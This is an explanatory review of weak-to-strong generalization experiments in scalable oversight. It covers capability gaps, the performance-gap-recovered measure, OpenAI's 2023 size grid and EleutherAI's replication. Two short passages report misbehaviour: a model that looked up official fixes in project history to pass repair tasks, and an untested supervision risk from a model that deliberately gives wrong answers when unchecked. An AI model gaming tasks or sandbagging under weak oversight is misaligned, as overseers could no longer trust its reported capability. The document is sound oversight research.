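# Student size, supervisor strength, capability gap and model family in experiments on AI oversight

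## What a scaling check can change

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. AI assistants are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, argued that this method may fail once models are more capable than their raters. For example, a model might write a million lines of complicated code, and no reviewer could reliably judge whether it was safe or followed the user's intentions.

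Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a model that outdoes them at everything, so researchers run a smaller version of the experiment. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a larger model stands in for the superhuman system. Both work on tasks whose right answers the researchers already know, so the researchers can measure how well the supervision worked.

Human supervisors in some fields have already run into this difficulty. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, for which specialists had supplied the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and the corrected solution agreed with the model each time. In *How Good Are Frontier Models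 at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit cases that graders had marked as model errors. On three benchmarks that draw on published exercises, the physicists traced 148 of 152 such cases to a faulty question, reference answer or grading program, and four to the model.

A single small experiment covers only the models in it. A scaling check tests whether a result about an alignment method (a method for getting a model to do what people intend) still holds when the models are larger or more capable. The meaning of the result depends on which models the experimenter makes more capable.

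### Student, supervisor and gap

The student is the model being trained or overseen, and the supervisor is the model or person whose labels, scores or verdicts train or check it. The student is usually the stronger of the two. Capability is how well each performs on a stated task or set of tasks. For example, when a bakery owner checks the accounts that a hired bookkeeper prepares, the bookkeeper is the student and the owner is the supervisor. If both take the same bookkeeping exam and the bookkeeper scores 70 out of 100 and the owner 40, those scores measure their capability.

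The capability gap is the student's capability minus the supervisor's. The owner, who supervises, scores 40 and the bookkeeper, who is the student, scores 70, so the gap is 30 points. The capability level is how capable the pair is overall, and the average of their scores, 55, is an adequate measure of it. If the owner takes evening classes and reaches 60, then hires a bookkeeper who scores 90, the level rises by 20 points and the gap is still 30.

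A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built with similar architecture (the layout of the network), training data and training method. Models from different families may get the same score but make different mistakes. This matters for oversight because a supervisor will tend to miss mistakes that its own training did not prepare it to catch.

Because the gap is the result of a subtraction, an experimenter can freely set only two of the three quantities. With the bookkeeper at 70 and the owner at 40, the gap is 30, and nobody can change it without changing one of the people. Suppose the quality of the finished accounts follows this rule, with numbers invented for the purpose:

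score = 10 + 0.4 × student + 0.3 × supervisor

| Change from the start | Student | Supervisor | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Student improves by 10 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 54 |
| Supervisor weakens by 10 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 47 |
| Student improves by 5, supervisor weakens by 5 | 75 | 35 | 40 | 50.5 |
| Both improve by 10 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 57 |

Of the three rows with a gap of 40, one scores 4 points above the starting score, one scores 3 points below it, and one is almost unchanged. The largest gain, 7 points, is in the row where the gap did not change.

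Algebra gives the same result. If we write the student as supervisor plus gap, the rule becomes 10 + 0.7 × supervisor + 0.4 × gap, so a wider gap seems to help. If we write the supervisor as student minus gap, it becomes 10 + 0.7 × student − 0.3 × gap, so a wider gap seems to hurt. Both formulas give the same prediction for every pair, so "the effect of the gap" is meaningful only if we say what the experimenter held fixed. Demographers have the same problem because age is the current year minus the birth year, so no survey can vary age while holding both years fixed.

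*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that smaller capability gaps bring larger improvements. In its experiments, one language model, the supervisor, writes sample answers, and another, the student, learns from them. The paper's example compares a supervisor of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights inside a model) with one of 1.5 billion, and the student has 7 billion both times. Only the supervisor changed, so the comparison shows that a bigger supervisor helped.

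The next finding is that larger students improve more. The example compares a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor teaching a 3-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion supervisor teaching a 7-billion student. In the second pair, both models are larger and the gap between them is wider, at 4 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Anyone who took "smaller gaps are better" as a general law would have predicted the opposite result. Comparing 3-billion and 7-billion students under the same 1.5-billion supervisor would isolate the effect of student size.

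### Parameters, compute and capability

Those pairs also show how loosely people use the word "gap". Researchers often describe a model's strength by its parameter count or its pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its first and longest phase of training. Neither number measures capability, though both are much easier to obtain than a capability measurement.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, approximate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers should increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportions as their compute budget grows. Compute then grows with roughly the square of the parameter count, so doubling the parameters takes about four times the compute, and ten times the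 compute allows only about 3.2 times the parameters. Burns and colleagues plotted their models by pretraining compute over a range of seven powers of ten, which would correspond to a range of roughly 3,200 times in parameters if tokens grew in proportion to parameters.

The research group EleutherAI used the rule to place its own models, a student with 8 billion parameters and a supervisor with 0.5 billion, on OpenAI's chart. The student has 16 times as many parameters as the supervisor, which becomes 256 times the compute under the rule. EleutherAI also had to guess the size of GPT-4, which it put at around 2 trillion parameters.

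The best ratio of training tokens to parameters seems fairly stable. Hoffmann and colleagues found about 20 tokens per parameter, while *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts it at 10 to 12, with no clear trend as compute grows. But the approximation is less accurate when developers depart from this ratio, which they often have reason to do. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget, and a developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run will train it far longer. For example, Xiao and colleagues give 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion version that EleutherAI used as its student. By the formula above, that model took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train. This is more than the roughly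 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and which has 70 billion parameters, about nine times as many.

Models can differ in capability even when both numbers match. Xiao and colleagues proposed a measure of this difference, called capability density. They trained a series of small reference models of different sizes, then fitted one curve from parameter count to loss and another from loss to benchmark score. Using the curves in reverse, they estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match another model's score. Density is that number divided by the other model's actual parameter count. A model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 performs like a reference model with 12 billion.

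Llama 1, from February 2023, has a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, have densities of about 3. So two models with the same parameter count can differ thirtyfold in effective size. MiniCPM-1, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched Mistral-7B about four months after Mistral-7B came out. Across 29 open models, the highest available density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the later journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months. The exact figures depend on the benchmarks, and some developers may have trained on material close to the test questions, which would inflate their models' densities. A thirtyfold difference would still be large after a sizeable correction for these errors.

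Parameter count works better within one model family, though not perfectly. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B and 3B had lower density than the larger Llama model that Meta cut down and retrained to make them.

Density covers only base models, which are models straight after pretraining. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, changes scores without adding parameters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports average win rates on two tests of instruction following. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from about 23 to 45.5 with the paper's best tuning method, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 35.2 without extra tuning. The small model that served as supervisor had gone through a more ordinary kind of tuning and averaged 37.8. The supervisor therefore had fewer parameters than its student but started out slightly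 ahead on the paper's own measure, which made the capability gap negative.

Reasoning effort is another, newer complication. Many current models have a setting that controls how much computation they spend on an answer, without changing the weights. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models at different settings. On the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna got 25.3% right with reasoning off and 96.7% at the highest setting tested. The related GPT-5.6-terra went from 7.3% to 97.0%. With Terra as the student and Luna as the supervisor, the student would score 18 points below the supervisor with reasoning off, 14 points above it at low effort and almost the same at the highest setting.

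More effort does not help every model equally. Deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses is easy for strong models. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), more effort raised GPT-5.5 only from 95.0% to 95.6% but raised the much weaker GPT-5 Nano from 77.0% to 84.3%. Turning up the effort of both shrinks the gap between them from 18 points to about 11. More effort can also lower scores. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, found that GPT-6 and Claude models gained 1.9 to 11.5 points between the high and extra-high settings, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did worse at high effort than at medium.

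Effort can also change what a model does. On a set of software repair tasks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest setting. When they removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at the highest setting dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of its apparent capability had come from looking up the answer.

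Grading errors can also distort a capability gap. Before the audit by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5% on PHYBench, a set of physics problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%. The grading program had given no credit for correct answers written in an equivalent algebraic form. After the corrections, which also removed 13 of the 100 questions, the scores were 90.2% and 89.9%, and Gemini's 20-point lead was gone. A capability gap therefore needs a stated measure, a stated effort setting and a sound answer key, but most published gaps come with only a pair of parameter counts.

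### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a stronger model (training an already trained model further) on labels that a weaker model produced. The common measure of its success comes from OpenAI's 2023 experiment, and it requires three training runs. The researcher first fine-tunes a small model on correct labels, and this model becomes the supervisor. The supervisor labels a fresh set of examples, mistakes included, and a larger model learns from those labels. That is the student. Another copy of the larger model learns from correct labels, and its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could have done. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

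PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means that it did worse. The measure is still in use, for example in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), where a group of AI agents had to raise it.

The denominator of PGR is a capability gap: the strong ceiling, which measures the student model's capability on the task, minus the supervisor's score. The numerator also subtracts the supervisor's score, so changing that score changes both. Suppose a student scores 80 and its ceiling is 90. PGR is 20/30, or 0.67, with a supervisor that scores 60, and 5/15, or 0.33, with a supervisor that scores 75, even though the student has the same score and falls 10 points short of its ceiling in both cases.

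PGR can fall even when the student improves. If the better supervisor lifts the student from 80 to 82, PGR is 7/15, or 0.47, well under the earlier 0.67. Switching to a stronger student can also lower PGR. If the new student has a ceiling of 100 and reaches 85 with the supervisor still at 60, it beats the old student by 5 points, but its PGR is 25/40, or 0.63, slightly lower than before.

PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. With a supervisor at 88 and a ceiling at 90, one extra point for the student moves PGR by 0.5, and a one-point difference is often within test noise. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its later comparisons because supervisor, student and ceiling all had nearly perfect scores. A reader needs all three scores from each experiment to compare their PGR values.

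### Four pure designs

We call a scaling check pure if it makes one kind of change and holds the rest fixed. There are four pure designs.

An experimenter can *raise only the student's ability*. The owner stays at 40 and hires bookkeepers who score 60, then 70, then 80, so the gap and the level both rise. This is the closest match to the situation that worries safety researchers, in which human raters' ability stays about the same while the models they supervise improve. The experiment tests whether the outcome keeps improving, levels off or gets worse as the gap widens. Since the strong ceiling rises with the student, PGR and the plain score may move in different directions, and the experimenter should report both.

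*Raising only the supervisor's capability* while the student stays fixed narrows the gap and raises the overall level. This design measures the benefit of better supervision, whether it comes from more skilled raters, AI tools that help a reviewer, or a larger model in the supervisor's place. It cannot show how well that supervision would work with a stronger student. If PGR is the only measure, a negative result is harder to interpret than it looks, for the reason in the arithmetic above.

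*Raise both at a constant gap.* Owner and bookkeeper each gain 10 points. Only the level changes, so the design tests whether a finding about small models carries over to larger models with the same gap. This bears on bootstrapping, a proposal Burns and colleagues discuss, in which each model supervises a slightly more capable one, which then supervises the next. The gap is hard to keep constant. A supervisor and student with 1 and 4 billion parameters have the same size ratio as a pair with 10 and 40 billion, but their scores may not be equally far apart. On any test that stops at 100, the gap must also eventually close as both models approach the top.

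Another check is to swap the model family while keeping measured capability the same. In the bookkeeper example, the owner hires a bookkeeper from another college who also scores 70. The values for student, supervisor and gap stay the same, but the pattern of mistakes changes. If the finding disappears, it probably depended on something the original models shared, such as their training data. OpenAI's 2023 experiment could not test this because all its models had the same general architecture and pretraining dataset as GPT-4. The models have to be matched on measured scores because two models from different developers may have the same parameter count but very different capability. EleutherAI used a Llama student and a Qwen supervisor, which differ from OpenAI's models in both family and size, so either could explain any difference between the two sets of results.

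## OpenAI's 2023 grid of student and supervisor sizes

Most later scaling checks copy or criticise the experiment that Burns and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2023. They used smaller base models from the GPT-4 family to supervise larger ones, in many combinations of sizes. The results form a grid of student size against supervisor size, so a reader can see the effect of changing one while the other stays fixed.

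The models shared an architecture and pretraining data. Their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude (powers of ten), and their parameter counts spanned about three and a half. The largest was GPT-4.

### The three tasks

For each pair, Burns and colleagues did the three training runs that PGR requires. They trained the supervisor on half of the training data and had it label the other half, so its labels contained the kind of mistakes it would make on new questions.

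The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions, with about as many yes as no answers, so guessing scores 50%. They split each multiple-choice question into several, each about whether one of the options was right. The supervisor's labels were probabilities, such as 60% or 95%, so they included how confident the supervisor was in each answer.

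In the chess task, the model reads the moves of a game so far and has to write the best next move. The puzzles came from the website Lichess. The supervisor's label was the single move it rated most likely, without the probability it gave that move.

The remaining task was reward modelling. A reward model scores an assistant's replies, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback developers train the assistant to get high scores from it. OpenAI had data in which human raters compared replies to the same user, and the model had to predict which of two replies the rater preferred. Of the tasks, this is the closest to how developers align assistants. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the predictions and did not use the resulting reward models to train an assistant.

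The team held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets while developing its methods, so the researchers are less likely to have adjusted the methods, perhaps unknowingly, to suit the widest capability gaps.

### Changing one size at a time

On every task, the students outperformed their supervisors at nearly every combination of sizes. The margin depended on the task and on which model was larger.

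On the language tasks, the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the student and the supervisor. Burns and colleagues found a PGR above 20% even when a very weak supervisor trained a student with many orders of magnitude more compute. For the largest students, PGR was often above 50%.

PGR rises with student size even though a larger student also has a higher ceiling. This means the student's lead over its supervisor grows by a larger factor than the ceiling's lead does.

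In these language results, PGR rises with the size of each model, so a wider gap raises PGR when it comes from a larger student and lowers it when it comes from a smaller supervisor. The results also suggest that PGR would rise if both models grew and the ratio between their sizes stayed the same.

On chess, by contrast, performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student grew and the supervisor stayed fixed. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and the students' accuracy stayed flat as they grew, although their ceilings kept rising. PGR could exceed 40% when the gap between student and supervisor was small. A larger supervisor raised PGR substantially, so a wider gap lowered PGR whether it came from a larger student or a smaller supervisor.

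The researchers also compared the chess students with the same models without fine-tuning. The pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1,800 or higher, so the models had some knowledge of chess before fine-tuning. Some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the model of the same size without fine-tuning.

On reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10%. It almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

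Keeping the supervisor fixed while the student grows is the case closest to people overseeing ever stronger models, and the results differed by task. As the student grew, it used a larger share of its ability beyond the supervisor's on language tasks and a smaller share on chess. On reward modelling it used little at any size. Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the language and reward-modelling results as an open question.

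### Methods that help only at some gaps

The team then looked for training methods that would recover more of the gap. No method worked on every task, and the ranking of methods changed with the sizes of the models.

| Task | Plain training as the student grows | Method that helped | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | PGR rises | Confidence loss | Wide gaps; slightly worse than plain training for smaller students |
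| Chess puzzles | PGR falls | Training through intermediate sizes | Mostly larger students |
| Reward modelling | PGR stays low | Extra fine-tuning on conversations, without ratings | Adds roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR |

In plain training, the student pays a penalty whenever its answer differs from the supervisor's label, even when the label is wrong. The confidence loss adds a second penalty for differing from the student's own answer, once that answer has been rounded to a firm yes or no:

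loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the student puts less probability on the target answer. The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts. Using this loss is the same as training the student on a blend of the two targets.

Suppose the right answer is yes, and the supervisor gives it a probability of 10% while the student gives it 80%. Plain training pulls the student towards 10%. The confidence loss rounds the student's 80% up to 100% and blends it with the supervisor's 10%. The resulting target is 55% if α is 0.5. If α is 0.75, the target is 77.5%, so the student stays close to its original answer.

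The researchers adjust the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half of the examples in each batch (the group of examples the model trains on at one time) round to yes, which matches the even split in their datasets. Otherwise a student could lower its penalty by confidently answering yes to everything. This step makes the method practical only for questions with a few possible answers. The weight α rises from zero to its full value over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels have the most influence at the beginning.

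With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training, probably because small students are often confident and wrong, and the loss strengthens those mistakes too. The loss also had little effect or hurt performance on datasets where larger models score lower even with correct labels.

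A research group that could run only small models would therefore have discarded the confidence loss after trying it. EleutherAI's models fall in the size range where the loss makes little difference, and it warned that its negative results might not hold for larger models.

Burns and colleagues set the maximum α at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. The results therefore do not show how much of the jump at the widest gap comes from the larger student and how much from the heavier weight on its own predictions.

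The bootstrapping proposal mentioned earlier is to train through intermediate model sizes. The chess experiment used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, and each labelled new puzzles for the next model. As the gap between supervisor and student widened, accuracy kept rising with bootstrapping but flattened with plain training.

An example with invented numbers shows why this depends on the task. Suppose the supervisor scores 20 and three successively larger students have ceilings of 40, 60 and 80. If PGR falls as the gap widens, as on chess, each short step might recover half of the gap and a single long step only a tenth. The three short steps then reach 30, 45 and 62.5, while the long step reaches 26. If PGR rises with student size, as on the language tasks, each short step might recover a quarter of the gap and the long step half. The short steps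 then end at about 45 and the long step at 50.

This fits the preliminary results outside chess, where bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. The reward-modelling result is less informative because accuracies on that task ranged only from about 60% to 72%. With PGR near 10% at every gap, the same arithmetic predicts a gain of about one point, which would be easy to miss.

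For reward modelling, the researchers instead fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring the raters' preferences, before training it on the weak labels. They gave the strong ceiling the same extra fine-tuning, so a higher ceiling could not explain the gain. However, people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the student may have picked up hints that a weak supervisor could not have given it.

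How well prompting compared with fine-tuning also depended on student size. On seven language tasks, the researchers put five examples with the supervisor's labels into the student's prompt and did no training. Small students did poorly. The largest students did about as well as with plain fine-tuning, or better, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still generally better than prompting.

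### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student trained on its supervisor's labels could learn to match them perfectly. It would then make all the same mistakes, and PGR would be zero. Plain training on unlimited data should lead to this result, but the students in the experiment trained on limited data, for a few passes at most.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found students agreeing with their supervisors on noticeably more questions than the supervisors got right, so some of the shared answers must have been wrong. Student accuracy also tended to fall during training when the gap between student and supervisor was wide. On reward modelling, it rose at first and then dropped before the student had gone through the data once.

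Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 points on reward modelling and about 15 points on the language tasks. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking against correct labels, which nobody would have for a superhuman model.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model should be better at fitting any pattern, including a pattern of mistakes. They suggested that the errors of a much smaller model may be hard to learn, at least from limited data. If so, the errors act more like noise, and the student learns the rule behind the correct labels.

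The researchers tested simulated supervisors that made different kinds of mistakes. In a simple version, the supervisors and the student were small classifiers trained on the internal values that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of these values, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's computation exactly, including its mistakes, and it performed hardly better than the supervisor.

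The researchers then made a second set of labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. The student could not predict which labels were wrong, and it was much more accurate than the labels it had trained on. When the researchers combined the two kinds of error, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Its accuracy was roughly what the supervisor's had been before they added the noise.

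The team also fine-tuned language models on several sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors on different questions, such as the longest ones or those the strong model found hardest. PGR varied widely between these sets. Supervisor accuracy therefore does not by itself determine PGR, even for a fixed student, and a supervisor from another model family could give a different result at the same accuracy.

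In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to the end of every question and asked the student for its own, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt.

| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, verdict in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss still helped on a few tasks, but its average effect is small compared with the variation between tasks, which Burns and colleagues report as ±0.108.

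This matters because superhuman models may be very good at predicting what people think, as they will probably have read an enormous amount of human writing, including its mistakes. The models in the grid had no such preparation for predicting the errors of a small language model. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency, and list it as one of two main ways their experiment differs from the problem of supervising superhuman AI. They also warned, in their announcement of the work, that future models may find human errors easier to imitate, which could make generalisation harder.

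Real human supervision probably lies between the grid and the test that put the supervisor's verdict in the question, because people's mistakes are easier to predict than random noise but harder to predict than mistakes stated in the question. The grid therefore gives an optimistic estimate, and larger students, which copied less in the grid, could copy more when the supervisors are people.

### Answers the student had already seen

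The other difference Burns and colleagues stress is pretraining leakage. The students were pretrained on large amounts of text written by people, which very likely included simple science questions like those in one of the datasets. A student that has seen people answer such questions correctly needs little help from the weak labels to answer them. Superhuman abilities would not appear in human text in the same way, so they may be harder to bring out.

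Fine-tuning a large model on weak labels, despite their errors, made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal values. Before this fine-tuning, the researchers used correct labels to train a simple classifier on those values, and it scored 72% on average. A new classifier trained the same way after the fine-tuning scored 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

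To test leakage, the team used vision models as students. These models had been trained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels, so they had never seen the names of the categories in the test. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It labelled 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The team used those labels to train a simple classifier on top of each student, then tested it on another 10,000 pictures.

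| Model | Student's score | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (supervisor) | 56.6% | | |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students outperformed AlexNet without having seen any labels in pretraining, so leakage cannot explain every success. The two rows are also a real example of the PGR problem described earlier. The stronger student scored 3.5 points higher, but its PGR was about 16 points lower because its ceiling was much higher.

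The AlexNet experiment is also the only part of the study in which supervisor and student come from different families. AlexNet and the DINO models differ in architecture and training method. The researchers had no supervisor from the students' own family with AlexNet's accuracy, so they could not measure how much the change of family mattered. The two students also differ from each other in both architecture and strength. The result shows that weak supervision can work across families in one image task, with a supervisor only 7 to 18 points below the students' ceilings.

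Another appendix looks at a different limit on human supervision, which is that people may be able to label easy problems correctly but not hard ones. Lichess rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a game between the puzzle and the player, so a higher rating means a harder puzzle. The researchers fine-tuned models on correctly labeled puzzles below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. The models did about as well as they had without the fine-tuning, or slightly worse. They improved on easier puzzles, often up to a rating of 1,500 or higher. But on the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

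### Claims about superhuman students

The grid supports the claim that a student trained on flawed labels can outperform its supervisor. Before the experiment, it was an open question whether students would learn only to imitate their supervisors, and in nearly every case they learned more than that. The evidence covers one family of language models and two vision models, on tasks where the students already had much of the ability they needed.

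It also supports a warning about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training assistants. On reward modelling, plain training on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded in the 2023 paper that reinforcement learning from human feedback "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without additional work, and changed this to "may scale poorly" in the conference version a year later. The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment measured how well models predict human preferences and did not include the reinforcement learning step.

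Claims about how much of a superhuman model's ability people could bring out extrapolate beyond the grid. Calculating PGR requires a strong ceiling, which requires correct labels, and nobody will have those for tasks that people cannot check. The largest student was GPT-4, and the researchers knew the right answers to every question they gave it. A trend that rises up to GPT-4 may continue, level off or reverse beyond it. The chess results show a trend in the wrong direction even within the tested range.

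People also have no place on the supervisor axis, because it measures pretraining compute. Burns and colleagues sketched a plan in which people would align a moderately superhuman model that could then do alignment research. As an example of the gap people might have to bridge, they gave four orders of magnitude of effective compute. The grid covers wider gaps than that, but the comparison is useful only if someone can say which supervisor in the grid is as capable as a person on the tasks that matter. The researchers suggested using real people to check the analogy, for example by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models.

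The grid also doesn't show which training method to choose for superhuman models. The confidence loss was the best method at the widest gap on language tasks, but it did not work on reward modelling and was slightly harmful for small students. Its success may not extend to larger gaps, because the ranking of methods could change again.

Finally, the students were base models with no apparent aims of their own. The plan assumes that such models will not have long-term goals, and so will not pretend to be aligned. The experiments did not test a model that deliberately gives wrong answers when its supervisor cannot check them. They also did not test whether a reward model trained on weak labels would stay accurate when another model was optimized to get high scores from it, which the researchers listed as future work.

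### How later papers describe the result

Burns and colleagues explain in a footnote to the 2023 paper that they did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 themselves. They use the names as a scale of ability. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from the GPT-4 family that is about as strong as GPT-2.

Several later papers drop the word "level". *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) describes strong models "like GPT-4" learning from weak supervisors "like GPT-2". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 as its example of a student and GPT-2 as its example of a teacher. The wording is loose, and a reader could take the model names as illustrations.

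The introduction to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) names a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the weaker teacher and cites the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) cites the same paper and states that GPT-4 fine-tuned on GPT-2's labels outperforms GPT-2.

The supervisors and students in the language grid learned from the same data, so the grid provides no evidence that weak supervision works between model families. Using GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 would have tested this, because GPT-2 comes from an older family with different pretraining data. That test would also have been closer to the case of people supervising AI. A shared family could make the supervisor's labels easier for the student to learn from, or the supervisor's mistakes easier to copy, and the grid cannot show which.

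The mistake matters little in these four papers because their proofs do not depend on which models OpenAI used. It would matter in a paper that cited the grid as evidence about mixed pairs of models. The easiest way to avoid it is to keep the word "level". The conference version by Burns and colleagues also uses "GPT-2-level", but its introduction omits the footnote, so a reader who starts there is more likely to misread the phrase.

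The opening of OpenAI's announcement can also mislead. In it, Burns and colleagues wrote that a GPT-2-level model could elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities". Further down, they explained that the resulting model usually performs between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, and that the method does not work on ChatGPT preference data. Quoting only the opening would present the best result on one kind of task as if it applied to GPT-4's abilities in general.

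*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites the 2023 experiment as showing that the weak-to-strong approach behind its judges is "viable in principle". The paper uses a different kind of oversight, in which a weaker model reads an argument between two stronger ones and decides whether a proposed answer is right.

The grid supports this only in part. It has supervisors that label data and students that learn from the labels, but no judges that read arguments. The gain came from students that became more accurate than their labels, while the supervisors did not improve. A judge that only gives verdicts has no student to make up for its mistakes. Burns and colleagues make the same distinction between methods that help people supervise better and their own method, which tries to get good behaviour from a model despite poor supervision.

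The experiment becomes more relevant if developers later train a model on the judge's verdicts, as Elasky and colleagues have in mind. In that case, the grid gives some reason to expect that the trained model could outperform its judge. But reward modelling is the task in the grid closest to judging answers for training, and plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap on it.

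## Small open models, and one attempt to move a method to a production model

OpenAI could test a grid of model sizes because it had trained a long series of related models. Most other researchers rely on models that anyone can download, and they usually test one pair or a few. One pair can show an effect at those sizes but not a trend across sizes.

These studies differ from OpenAI's in model family as well as model size, often in data, and sometimes in scoring. A finding that reappears despite these changes probably does not depend on any of them, but if it fails to reappear, any of the changes could be the cause.

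### EleutherAI's mixed pair

EleutherAI repeated OpenAI's language experiments with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Meta's Llama 3 8B as the student. The group used the same 22 datasets, one of them in two versions, and added two more, for a total of 25.

It scored the models by ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random question whose answer is yes higher than a random question whose answer is no. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Four datasets had no gap to recover, and on each of the other 21 the student outperformed its supervisor.

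OpenAI's language grid had no pairs from different families, so this result is new evidence that weak-to-strong training can work across model families. It does not measure how much model family matters, because EleutherAI had no Llama supervisor of the same accuracy for comparison.

Burns and colleagues had needed correct labels to find the best time to stop training. EleutherAI instead held back some examples that the supervisor had labelled and kept the version of the student that best matched those labels. This rule may favour students that copy the supervisor's mistakes, but the student still came out ahead on all 21 datasets.

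EleutherAI then tested the confidence loss, OpenAI's extra penalty for departing from the student's own firm answer. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the loss made no difference, the probability of doing at least this well (the p-value) would be about 0.013, counting only which method won on each dataset. EleutherAI used two statistical tests that also account for the size of each difference, and they gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

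The second test ranks the 21 differences by size, from smallest to largest. Its p-value implies that the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse ranked around 15th on average, and the 16 where it did better around 10th. So the loss helped on most datasets, but the differences tended to be larger where it hurt.

The group's other ideas did no better. In one, the student relabelled its own training data, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama on the new labels. The student was more accurate than its supervisor, so its labels should have been better, but two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. In another, the researchers trained a simple classifier on Llama's activations and dropped the 10% of examples where it disagreed most with the supervisor. This did worse than plain training overall. EleutherAI suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly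 all of Llama's knowledge about these tasks. Some of these methods may also need a larger student.

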